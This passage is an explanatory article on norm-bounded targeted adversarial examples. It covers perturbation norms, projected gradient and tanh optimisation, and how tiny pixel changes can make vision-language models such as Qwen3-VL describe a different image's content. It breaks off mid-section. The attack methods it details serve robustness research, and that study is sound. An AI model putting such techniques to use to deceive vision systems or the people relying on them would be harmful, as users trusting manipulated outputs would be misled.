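# Norm-bounded targeted adversarial examples: how small a perturbation can be, whether people see it, and whether it succeeds

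## What is a norm-bounded attack on an internal representation?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would still recognise it correctly. In an image, the alteration is usually a small change to the colours of many pixels. An attack is norm-bounded when the attacker sets a limit in advance on the size of these changes, measured with a mathematical function called a norm. It is targeted when the attacker also chooses what the model should mistake the image for. Most early research tried to change the label that an image classifier outputs. The attacks discussed here try to change a network's internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, so that they match the numbers it computes for another image.

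In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) took a photograph of a dog and some sunlit stone steps and changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest), or 1.6% of the range. They then asked Qwen3-VL, a model that receives images and text and answers in text, about the altered photograph. It described a tabby cat lying on the steps. The cat came from a second photograph, which they had used to compute the changes but did not show to the model when they questioned it.

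### Pixels, layers and visual tokens

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one for red, one for green and one for blue. In the usual 8-bit format, each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers mostly divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A 384 × 384 pixel image is a list of 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 numbers, and a neural network is a function that takes this list as input.

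The function works in layers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a simple classifier as a chain

$$F = \mathrm{softmax} \circ F_n \circ F_{n-1} \circ \cdots \circ F_1,$$

where each layer combines the previous layer's numbers using learned weights and a simple nonlinear function, and the softmax at the end turns the last numbers into probabilities, one per class. The list of numbers that comes out of layer k is the image's representation at that layer, written φₖ(x). Single entries in the list are not especially meaningful. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated one unit of a layer, and then the images that lay furthest along a random direction through all the units. Both collections shared recognisable features, so they concluded that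 the content sits in the space as a whole. An attacker who wants a network to treat one image as another therefore has good reason to match the whole list.

A vision-language model adds a step because its language part takes a sequence of vectors as input, one for each piece of text. The Qwen3-VL technical report (Qwen, 2025) describes three modules. A vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of small square patches and computes a vector for each. A merger then compresses every 2 × 2 block of these vectors into one vector, called a visual token, of the length that the language model uses. The language model processes the visual tokens alongside the question and has no other access to the image.

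Each token corresponds to a fixed block of the image, whatever the image shows, although the encoder also mixes in some information from the surrounding area. The number of tokens increases with image size in small steps, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes for the Qwen series. Two images of the same size therefore give sequences of the same length, which an attacker can compare block by block.

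Qwen3-VL's language model receives image tokens at its input and three more sets, which the merger modules compute from intermediate layers of the encoder. It adds these three sets to the outputs of its first three layers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, gave the sets different versions of the same photograph. When they recoloured an object from red to blue in the input tokens only, 65–74% of the answers about that object changed in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. When they recoloured it only in the three later sets, no answers changed. An older model with a similar design showed the reverse pattern. These were ordinary colour edits, not attacks, but they suggest that in some models an attack that matches the wrong set of tokens might leave the answers unchanged.

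### Measuring the size of a change

Let x be the source image, the one that the attacker alters and that people should still see. The perturbation δ is the difference, value by value, between the altered image and x, so the altered image is x + δ. Carlini and Wagner give the general formula for its size:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Different choices of p give different norms. Suppose an attacker has four grey pixels, with one value each, and raises the first by 4 steps, lowers the second by 2, leaves the third alone and raises the fourth by 4. Then δ = (4, −2, 0, 4)/255.

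| Norm | What it measures | Value for this δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | how many values changed | 3 |
| 1-norm | sum of the absolute changes | (4 + 2 + 0 + 4)/255 = 10/255 ≈ 0.039 |
| 2-norm | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(16 + 4 + 0 + 16)/255 = 6/255 ≈ 0.024 |
| infinity norm | largest single change | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

The 0-norm is not a true norm, because the formula is undefined at p = 0. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner use it to count changed pixels rather than changed colour values. As p grows, the formula approaches the infinity norm, because the largest change increasingly determines the result.

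A change can be small in one norm and large in another. Suppose the attacker instead moves one pixel by 6 steps and leaves the other three alone. The 2-norm is still 6/255, but the infinity norm is now also 6/255, which exceeds a limit of 4/255. Moving all four pixels by 4 steps stays within that limit but raises the 2-norm to 8/255. An infinity-norm limit applies to each colour value separately, so moving one value by the full amount doesn't reduce how far the others can move. In the 384-pixel colour image, a perturbation that moves every value by the full 4/255 has a 2-norm of about 10.4. Comparing a 2-norm from one paper with an infinity norm from another therefore requires knowing the size of the images.

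ε is the bound on the perturbation, also called the attacker's budget. With ε = 4/255 under the infinity norm, a colour value of 120 can end up as any of the nine whole numbers from 116 to 124. With ε = 1/255, it can only end up as 119, 120 or 121.

The size of a perturbation can only be interpreted if its scale is known. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports an attack on GoogLeNet at ε = 0.007, which it gives as the size of one 8-bit step after GoogLeNet converts its input to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be nearly two 8-bit steps.

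### What the attacker optimises

An attacker finds δ by optimisation. A loss function assigns a number to each candidate image, and the attacker adjusts δ to move that number in the desired direction. The kinds of attack differ in what the loss measures.

An untargeted attack on a classifier raises the loss for the correct label. Any wrong label will do, so the classifier may label a photo of a dog as a sofa. Untargeted attacks on representations push the encoder's output away from its original value.

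In a label-targeted attack, the attacker picks a class, say "cat", and changes the image to lower the loss for that class, typically the negative logarithm of its probability. The attacker doesn't need to imitate a particular cat, because any image that the classifier puts in the class counts as a success. Some classes are much easier to reach than others from a given photograph, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random class, the easiest class and the hardest class.

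Language models have no list of classes, so an output-targeted attack specifies a text. If the chosen text consists of K tokens y*₁ to y*_K, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P\left(y^*_k \mid y^*_{<k},\, x+\delta,\, \text{prompt}\right),$$

which is small when the model finds each token of the text likely, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The question appears inside the formula. Zhang and colleagues, who ran such an attack for comparison, optimised for the question "What is the main object in this image?" with the name of a category as the answer. Nothing in that loss concerns what the model answers to a different question.

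In a representation-targeted attack, the attacker chooses a second image, the target image, and the loss is the distance between its representation and that of the altered source image. The attack uses no labels, texts or questions. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, do this with the output of a model's vision encoder, and the model then describes a military tank as an ambulance. Terms vary between papers. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, call the target image the guide, while a widely used survey by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, uses "target image" for the image that the attacker alters.

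With x_t for the target image and D for some measure of distance, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(\varphi(x+\delta),\, \varphi(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image, so a colour value of 2 cannot go down by 4 steps. For D, Sabour and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance at one layer of a classifier. (They write δ for the bound; *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) restates the same problem with ε.) Zhang and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths, and average it over every visual token in all four sets.

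The minimum in the formula may be well above zero, because when ε is small, even the closest representation the attack can reach may be far from the target's. A close match matters only if it changes the model's answers. Papers use different success criteria to judge this, so "attack success rate" can mean different things from one paper to the next.

This assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, that is, work out which way to change each colour value to lower the loss. Doing so takes white-box access, which Wiyatno and colleagues define as complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. An attack on the representation alone needs access only to the vision encoder. An attacker without such access can optimise δ on a surrogate, a similar model whose internals are available, and hope that δ transfers, meaning that it also works on the model they want to attack.

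### From labels to representations

Szegedy and colleagues made the first adversarial examples without setting a limit on the size of the perturbation δ. They minimised the sum of a penalty on the size of δ and the loss for a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. They varied the weight of the penalty to get the smallest perturbation they could find that still produced the label. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every perturbed image an ostrich, with an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

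They also reported the first transfer between networks, which was partial. On handwritten digits, perturbations computed for a small network caused errors on 6.6% of images in a slightly larger one, and those computed for the larger network caused errors on 20.3% in the smaller one. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the procedure around and fixed the size first. Their argument was about precision. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to a perturbation if every element of it is smaller than that. This leads straight to a limit on the largest single change, the infinity norm. Their fast gradient sign method then moves every value by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss for the correct label:

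$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where J is the loss that trained the network, θ its weights and y the correct label. This is an untargeted attack in a single step. A fixed ε also made it easy to compare attacks and models, since one could now ask what share of images falls within a given budget.

Sabour and colleagues kept the fixed infinity-norm bound, set mostly at 10/255, but targeted the internal representation of another image instead of a label. The network then usually gave the perturbed image the target image's class too, although the optimisation did not use class labels.

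### Two claims about small bounds

Much of this literature relies on the claim that a small norm means an invisible change. Akhtar and colleagues present the norm bound as the usual way to keep people from perceiving the manipulation. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) also aims for imperceptible perturbations and limits their infinity norm. Zini and colleagues note that users who cannot detect the perturbation may trust the manipulated output.

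Some older papers make more careful claims. Carlini and Wagner call norms reasonable approximations of how people judge similarity, though none is perfect. Sabour and colleagues concede that the infinity norm is not the best available measure of what people can tell apart, though they prefer it to the 2-norm. The precision argument covers only changes smaller than one step, and 4/255 is four whole steps, which an 8-bit file can store. Whether anyone notices a change that size depends on the viewer's eyesight, the screen and the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues use ε = 0.25, almost 64 steps, on handwritten digits on the grounds that people can still read them, which is a much weaker condition than not seeing the change.

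A targeted attack can fail under a small bound because the model resists it or because the attack is weak, so a failure doesn't show that the bound is too small for any attack to succeed. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier attacks that align representations had limited success at or below 4/255, and researchers rarely tested such small budgets, so vision-language models seemed robust in that range. Many of the earlier perturbations also had to transfer from a surrogate, which is harder than fooling one model with known weights.

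If both claims held at the same bound, viewers would have little to worry about, because any targeted perturbation that worked would be large enough to risk being seen. The danger is a range of ε, if one exists, where the attack works and people don't notice it. In the dog-to-cat example, 4/255 was enough for one photograph and one model, but we can't infer from it how often that happens or whether a person comparing the two photographs would have noticed the difference.

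## How is the bound enforced while the image is optimised?

An attacker who follows the gradient of a loss will push δ past any limit if that lowers the loss. The optimisation therefore has to keep each colour value within ε of its value in the source image and between 0 and 1. Researchers have used several methods for this, and not all of them guarantee the bound.

### Adding the size to the loss

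The oldest method is the size penalty of Szegedy and colleagues. As Wiyatno and colleagues write it, the attacker minimises

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2 + \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where t is the wrong label and c sets how heavily the size counts. In an attack on a representation, the distance to the target image's representation would take the place of 𝓛. The formula doesn't contain ε. The attacker picks c, runs the optimisation and only then finds out how large δ has become. If c is too large, the image barely changes and the attack fails. If c is too small, the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needed.

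Carlini and Wagner minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c·f(x + δ), where x is the image, δ is the perturbation, and f is zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target label. The weight c is on f rather than on the norm. They search for the smallest c that works with 20 rounds of binary search, each running 10,000 optimisation steps. In 70% of cases on handwritten digits, this choice of c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they found with any c.

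A penalty works badly with the infinity norm, which depends only on the largest change. Suppose one value has moved by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The penalty pulls back the first value and has no effect on the second, which can grow on the next step and become the largest in turn. Carlini and Wagner found that the optimisation got stuck going back and forth like this. They solved the problem by penalising every value that exceeds a threshold τ:

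$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\; 0).$$

(The formula leaves out the absolute value signs.) The threshold starts at 1. If all the changes are below the threshold, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and runs the optimisation again, stopping when they no longer all fit. This procedure searches for a small bound and doesn't let an attacker set one in advance. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a widely used library of attacks, notes that the original method doesn't ensure that δ stays within a given ε.

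### Clipping to a box

With a fixed ε, each colour value has its own permitted interval, from

$$\ell_i = \max(0,\; x_i - \varepsilon) \quad \text{to} \quad h_i = \min(1,\; x_i + \varepsilon).$$

Together these intervals form a box around the source image. Sabour and colleagues passed such a box to L-BFGS-B, an optimisation routine with built-in support for upper and lower limits. The routine estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients to choose each step. Estimating the curvature takes extra memory, and choosing the length of a step can take many additional evaluations of the loss, as *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) points out. Each evaluation takes a lot of computation on a large network.

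Projected gradient descent is simpler and needs only one gradient per step:

$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x' - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} \mathcal{L}),\; \ell,\; h\big).$$

Here x′ is the current altered image and α is the step size. The attacker moves every value by α in the direction that lowers the loss, then replaces any value outside its interval with the nearest end of the interval. This clipping is a projection because it gives the closest point in the box.

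For example, three grey pixels might have source values of 120, 60 and 253, with a bound of ε = 4/255 and a step size of α = 2/255. After a few steps, their values are 123, 59 and 254, and the attacker computes the next gradient.

| Source value | Permitted interval | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After clipping | δ × 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 116 to 124 | 123 | −0.8 | 125 | 124 | +4 |
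| 60 | 56 to 64 | 59 | +0.3 | 57 | 57 | −3 |
| 253 | 249 to 255 | 254 | −0.05 | 256 | 255 | +2 |

The first pixel stops at the bound, and the second stays inside its interval. The third is nearly white, so it stops at 255, the top of the valid range, although ε alone would allow 257. The attacker therefore has less room in very bright and very dark areas than ε suggests. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is sixteen times smaller, because the formula uses only the gradient's sign.

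The step size matters when ε is small. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) takes 300 steps of 2/255 within a bound of 16/255. Zhang and colleagues take up to 500 steps of 0.5/255 in their output-targeted comparison, at every bound from 1/255 to 16/255. They also tested a targeted version of PA-Attack, an earlier attack on vision encoders, with steps of 4/255 at the same bounds. When the bound is 1/255 or 2/255, a step of that size moves a value from anywhere in its allowed interval to one end, so the attack can only switch between the two extremes. PA-Attack also failed at 16/255, where its steps were short compared with the interval, so the step size can't be the only reason it failed. But we can't infer much about the model's robustness from the attack's failures at the smallest bounds.

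Projection onto a 2-norm ball looks different. If ρ is the largest permitted 2-norm, then

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{\rho}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

Before clipping, the three pixels had a perturbation of (+5, −3, +3)/255, with a 2-norm of about 6.6/255. For ρ = 4/255, the attacker multiplies all three changes by 0.61 and gets roughly (+3.1, −1.8, +1.8)/255. The change to the second pixel shrinks too, though it was already smaller than 4/255, because the 2-norm bound limits the combined size of the changes.

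### Building the bound into the variables

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any real number into one between −1 and 1. An attacker can therefore write

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \tanh(u)$$

and optimise u, which needs no limits at all. Zhang and colleagues do this in their main attack. They start from u = 0, which is the unaltered image, and take 500 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each variable's steps to a running average of its past gradients. The learning rate, which sets the typical length of a step, is 0.01. In 500 steps u can therefore travel to about 5, where δ is practically equal to ε.

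The reason to avoid clipping is that it interferes with optimisers that have a memory. Carlini and Wagner explain that clipping after each step changes the image behind the optimiser's back, so a running average of past gradients no longer fits the place where the image now is. Another option is to leave the variable free and clip only inside the loss. That creates flat spots: once a value has gone past the limit its gradient is zero, and nothing pulls it back even if a smaller value would be better. With tanh the gradient never quite reaches zero, but it does get small near the bound, since

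$$\frac{d\delta}{du} = \varepsilon\,(1 - \tanh^2 u).$$

When δ is at 90% of the bound, this slope has dropped to 19% of its initial value, and at 99% to about 2%.

Carlini and Wagner found little difference between projection and tanh when they used each to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 in images of handwritten digits. With their best loss function and a random target class, the average 2-norm of the perturbation was 3.41 with projection, 3.47 with tanh and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss, and all three methods always succeeded. The choice of loss function changed the result by up to a factor of three.

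The formula ε·tanh(u) keeps δ within the bound but ignores the valid range, so the pixel at 253 could still end up at nearly 257. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* manual deals with both limits by mapping u onto the permitted interval itself, which (apart from a constant that prevents numerical overflow) amounts to

$$x'_i = \ell_i + (h_i - \ell_i)\,\frac{\tanh(u_i) + 1}{2}.$$

For the pixel at 253, this gives values between 249 and 255. Setting u to 0 gives the midpoint, 252, so to start from the unaltered image, an attacker has to initialise u to about 0.35 for this pixel.

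Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, train a second neural network, a generator G, to produce the perturbation. They multiply its output by a factor that brings it within the bound:

$$\delta = G(x) \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\|G(x)\|_p}\right).$$

Methods that train a generator rescale its output to meet the bound, add the resulting perturbation δ to the image, and clip the sum to the valid pixel range. For the 2-norm, the scaling factor is the same as for projection onto a ball. For the infinity norm, rescaling δ gives a different result from clipping each of its values to ±ε. With ε = 4/255, rescaling turns (+5, −3, +3)/255 into (+4, −2.4, +2.4)/255, while clipping gives (+4, −3, +3)/255. When δ is rescaled, one extreme value therefore weakens the perturbation everywhere else in the image. Training the generator is slow, but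 it can then produce a new perturbation in milliseconds without access to the attacked model.

### Why the change spreads over the whole image

Over a short distance, a change δ alters the loss by approximately the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for value i. Under an infinity-norm bound, the way to make this sum as negative as possible is

$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i),$$

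which is the fast gradient sign step with the direction reversed. It uses the full budget on every value whose gradient isn't exactly zero, since unused budget can't go to another value. Under a 2-norm bound ρ, the best choice is δ = −ρg/‖g‖₂, which puts most of the change where the gradient is largest. This holds exactly only for a linear loss, but an iterative attack takes many short steps and each of them pushes in the same way.

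Poursaeed and colleagues saw the difference when they trained single patterns that make a classifier fail on most images. The pattern contained a bird-like shape in the top left corner under a 2-norm bound, while under an infinity-norm bound the generator spread the change to use the maximum allowed at each pixel.

For an image with n colour values, the two norms are related by

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\;\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

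A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An infinity-norm bound of 4/255 therefore permits a 2-norm of up to 388 × 4/255 ≈ 6.09. It also keeps PSNR, a similarity measure based on squared error, above about 36 decibels. A 2-norm bound of 6.09 limits individual values much less strictly, because it would allow 37 values to change from fully dark to fully bright if the rest stayed the same. To ensure that no value changes by more than 4/255, the 2-norm bound would have to be 4/255, almost 400 times smaller.

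The budgets a paper chooses for the 2-norm and the infinity norm may not be equivalent. Poursaeed and colleagues use 2000 for the 2-norm and 10 for the infinity norm, both on the scale from 0 to 255. On a 224 × 224 image, changing every value by 10 gives a 2-norm of about 3,880. A 2-norm budget of 2000, spread evenly, allows a change of only about 5.2 per value, so results under these two bounds don't describe perturbations of the same strength.

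### What happens between the optimiser and the model

Optimisers work with real numbers, but an 8-bit file stores pixel values only in whole steps. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the optimisation and round at the end. If rounding spoils the attack, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. This repair never failed, and they count successes only after it. They say rounding rarely matters for a change of 10% of the range, but their own perturbations are much smaller. In their 2-norm attack on ImageNet photographs with a random target class, the mean 2-norm was 0.96. If that were spread evenly over a 299 × 299 colour image, each value would change by less than half a step, and rounding would remove the whole perturbation.

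If the source is an 8-bit image and ε is a whole number of steps of 1/255, rounding cannot break the bound. For other values of ε it can. For example, a bound of 0.006 is about 1.5 steps, and a change of that size may round up to 2. At ε = 1/255, each value can only change by −1, 0 or 1 step, so rounding a perturbation of ε·tanh(u) gives a full step where |u| is above about 0.55 and leaves the source value unchanged elsewhere. Any change smaller than half a step rounds to zero, so 1/255 is the smallest practical bound for an 8-bit file.

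Preprocessing can also change the scale of ε, as in the GoogLeNet attack with ε = 0.007. If a model rescales pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], a bound of 4/255 on the rescaled values is a bound of only 2/255 on the original ones.

Resizing mixes neighbouring pixel values. If a model shrinks an image by averaging blocks of four pixels, changes of +4, −4, +4 and −4 steps cancel out, while four changes of +4 raise the average by 4. *ARIA* (Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) includes the resizing in the optimisation, in a form that gradients can pass through, so the attack can account for this mixing. The paper studies networks that compute a "fingerprint" of an image to match it to an original in a database, and some of its attacks reproduce the fingerprint of a chosen image.

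Zhang and colleagues resize the source photograph with the model's own preprocessing, perturb the resized version, and save the result at that size so the model doesn't resize it again. Their bound therefore limits the difference from the resized photograph. They note that PA-Attack had more pixels to perturb at the same ε because it ran on larger versions of the same images.

Lossy compression after optimisation can weaken the perturbation and can also move pixel values further than ε from the source. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by saving lossless PNG files, and they did not test whether their perturbations survive compression. Li and colleagues saved every altered image as a JPEG before testing it, and they note that most earlier work tested images with arbitrary real values. Their attacks still worked. An earlier fingerprinting model correctly matched 80.1% of manipulated images to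 their originals without the attack and none with it. That attack only had to prevent the correct match, which is easier than imitating a chosen image, so the result doesn't show whether a targeted perturbation of 4/255 would survive JPEG compression.

In video, the bound applies to each colour value in each frame. Zhang and colleagues used five-second clips of 150 frames, from which Qwen3-VL samples 10 at their main setting. They perturbed only those 10 frames, which they split into pairs and optimised separately. The attack works only if the model samples the same frames again, since otherwise it receives unaltered ones. Anyone playing the full clip would see an altered frame about every half second among unaltered ones, and a per-frame bound does not limit this flicker.

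The number of frames also makes it hard to compare a bound for video with one for still images. At ε = 1/255, a video of 10 frames of 896 × 512 pixels can change by a 2-norm of up to about 14.5. The largest still images in the same experiments can change by up to about 19.7 at ε = 4/255. The still images' ε is four times as large, but the 2-norm it permits is only about 1.4 times as large.

### Fixing the budget or searching for the smallest one

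Researchers commonly report an attack's performance in one of two ways. Zhang and colleagues fix ε at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and report the share of attempts that succeed at each. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image and report the average. A simple search, used in the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, raises ε in equal increments and repeats the one-step fast gradient sign attack until the label changes or ε reaches a maximum.

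Carlini and Wagner's infinity-norm results for ImageNet come from such searches. The target was either a random class or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

| Attack | Random class: mean size | Success | Least likely class: mean size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.006 (1.5 steps) | 100% | 0.01 (2.6 steps) | 100% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.01 (2.6 steps) | 99% | 0.03 (7.7 steps) | 98% |
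| Fast gradient sign | 0.064 (16 steps) | 2% | none | 0% |

The averages include only successful attempts, and an attempt counts as a success no matter how large the change is. A 100% success rate here is therefore not comparable with one at a fixed ε.

Carlini and Wagner write that they can change the classification to any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which would move each colour value by one step (1/255). But their average perturbation is one and a half steps for a random class and more than two and a half for the least likely class, so the claim may be true for some images but not for the typical one. Flipping the lowest bit is also more restrictive than a bound of 1/255, because it can only raise even values and lower odd ones. Their untargeted attack has a mean of 0.004, which is close to one step.

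The average of the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds doesn't show how much that value varies between images. If every image needs 4/255 on one model, while on another half the images need 1/255 and half need 7/255, the averages are the same. But at a fixed bound of 2/255, the attack never succeeds on the first model and succeeds half the time on the second. Readers can calculate the success rate at any bound if they have the smallest ε for every image, but not if they only have the success rate at one bound.

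A weak attack lowers the measured success rate at a fixed ε and raises the smallest ε that a search finds.

Searching for the smallest bound works well when the goal is to change a classifier's label, because the label changes at a definite point, but a representation moves towards its target gradually. When Sabour and colleagues attacked a late layer of a classifier, the remaining distance to the target's representation averaged 32% of the original distance at a bound of 5/255, 12% at 10/255 and 5% at 25/255. With no clear threshold in these results, a search for the smallest sufficient ε first needs a definition of success.

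## Why can a small change per pixel reach a distant representation?

A bound of 10/255 lets each colour value move by about 4% of its range. Within that bound, Sabour and colleagues removed 88% of the distance between an image's representation and that of an unrelated photograph. This is possible partly because a network adds up a very large number of inputs, and an attacker can make all the small changes push in the same direction. Researchers disagree about whether this effect is a sufficient explanation, and about how much depends on what the network has learned.

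### Many small changes add up

Consider a single unit that computes a weighted sum of all the colour values in a 224 × 224 image, of which there are 150,528. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by 4/255 and lowers each value with a negative weight by 4/255. Every change then increases the sum, by a total of

$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\varepsilon = 150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 23.6.$$

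If the attacker picked the signs at random instead, the contributions would mostly cancel. The total would average zero, with a standard deviation of

$$0.01 \times \frac{4}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.06.$$

Both perturbations have the same infinity norm and 2-norm, and they would look about equally noisy. But the aligned one has an effect 388 times larger, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

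If the colour values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the unit's sum is typically about 2.2 in size. The attack changes it by 23.6, about ten times as much. Even a change of 1/255 per colour value would move the sum by 5.9.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014 to counter the view that extreme nonlinearity in networks causes adversarial examples. They called the effect a sort of "accidental steganography", since a linear model responds to the signal that lines up with its weights even when other signals in the image are much stronger. They showed it in a linear model, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving each pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also trained a neural network on digits with random changes of ±0.25 added to every pixel.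 It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network without this training. The training helped little because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

### The square root of the number of inputs

If the weights have average size m and there are n of them, the aligned change is εmn. This seems to imply that an image with four times as many pixels is four times as vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that m doesn't stay the same. Researchers usually start training with smaller weights for units that have more inputs, because otherwise the units' outputs would grow with the number of inputs. The typical weight is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so the aligned change is proportional to

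$$\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

If the weights are exactly 1/√d and the colour values are evenly spread, the unit's ordinary value is about 0.58 at any image size. The effect of a 4/255 perturbation then depends on image size as follows.

| Image | Number of inputs d | √d | Aligned change at 4/255 | Multiple of the ordinary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 28 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
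| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 55 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 388 | 6.1 | 11 |
| 384 × 384, colour | 442,368 | 665 | 10.4 | 18 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth also holds for whole networks at the start of training, for a wide class of architectures. This class includes convolutional networks, in which each first-layer unit is connected only to a small patch of the image. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, which have shortcuts around layers. The growth is in the first-order effect, meaning the effect predicted from the gradient alone. For an infinity-norm attack, this effect is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

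They then tested whether this still holds after training. They used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels wide. They enlarged the images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Copying pixels adds no information, so the data can't have made the task harder. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. The sum of the gradient's absolute values grew with √d, as predicted, and the networks became easier to attack. Training on attacked images weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it.

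Their attack only had to raise the loss for the correct label. Matching a representation is much harder, because thousands of numbers have to reach chosen values at once, and a change that raises one may lower another. In a single linear layer with unrelated weights, moving K units by chosen amounts at once reduces the change available to each by a factor of roughly √K. For 4,096 units, that factor is 64, which would cut the change of 6.1 in the table to about 0.1. On this estimate, the linear argument easily explains a change of label, but a change to a whole representation is hard to explain this way.

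### The founding experiment

Sabour and colleagues tried it on Caffenet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Its input has 227 × 227 pixels with three color values each, or 154,587 values in total. They matched the target's representation at one layer, in most tests FC7, which outputs 4,096 numbers that the network uses to compute its class scores. A fixed bound of 10/255 on the change to each value worked for most images, and they raised it only for layers close to the input.

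In a first test with 100 random pairs of images, the network never gave the altered image its original class, and in 95% of cases it chose the target's class. In repeat tests on five other networks, the altered image took the target's class in 97% to 100% of cases. Three of these networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG CNN-S, were also ImageNet classifiers. The other two were versions of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, one of which also learned ImageNet objects. Networks other than the one used to optimise the images misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the target's class.

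Matching the target's class is a weak test of imitation, since any representation on the right side of a class boundary would pass. So they also found the three training images closest to each altered image in the representation space, leaving out the target itself, and compared them with the three closest to the target. If the altered image's representation is very close to the target's, the two lists should match.

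| Network | All three neighbours the same | At least two the same |
|---|---|---|
| Caffenet | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% |
| AlexNet, places | 91% | 100% |
| AlexNet, places and objects | 85% | 100% |

These figures come from 100 pairs per network, at 10/255 and with at most 500 optimisation steps.

A larger test on Caffenet used more than 20,000 pairs. At a bound of 5/255, the attack brought the distance to the target below 80% of its original value in 99.9% of pairs. At 10/255, only 8% of the altered images were still closer to their source than two images of the source's class are to each other on average. The altered image was often the target's nearest neighbour, and much closer to it than other images of the target's class are to their own nearest neighbours. However, all these pairs share the same 20 source images, five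 of them picked by hand. The test is therefore good evidence that the attack works for almost any target, but much weaker evidence that the choice of source doesn't matter.

The altered images' representations also resembled those of natural images. Sabour and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the neighbourhood of each target, and it described the altered image well. Images altered with Szegedy and colleagues' label-targeted method were assigned the intended class, but their representations didn't fit the model of the natural images around them. A single gradient-sign step towards the target's representation also gave a poor fit, so imitating the target closely seems to need many steps.

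### Later layers are easier to match

The attack gets much closer to the target at a late layer than at an early one. Sabour and colleagues divided the remaining distance to the target by the original distance between source and target, so 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. Conv2 is Caffenet's second convolutional layer.

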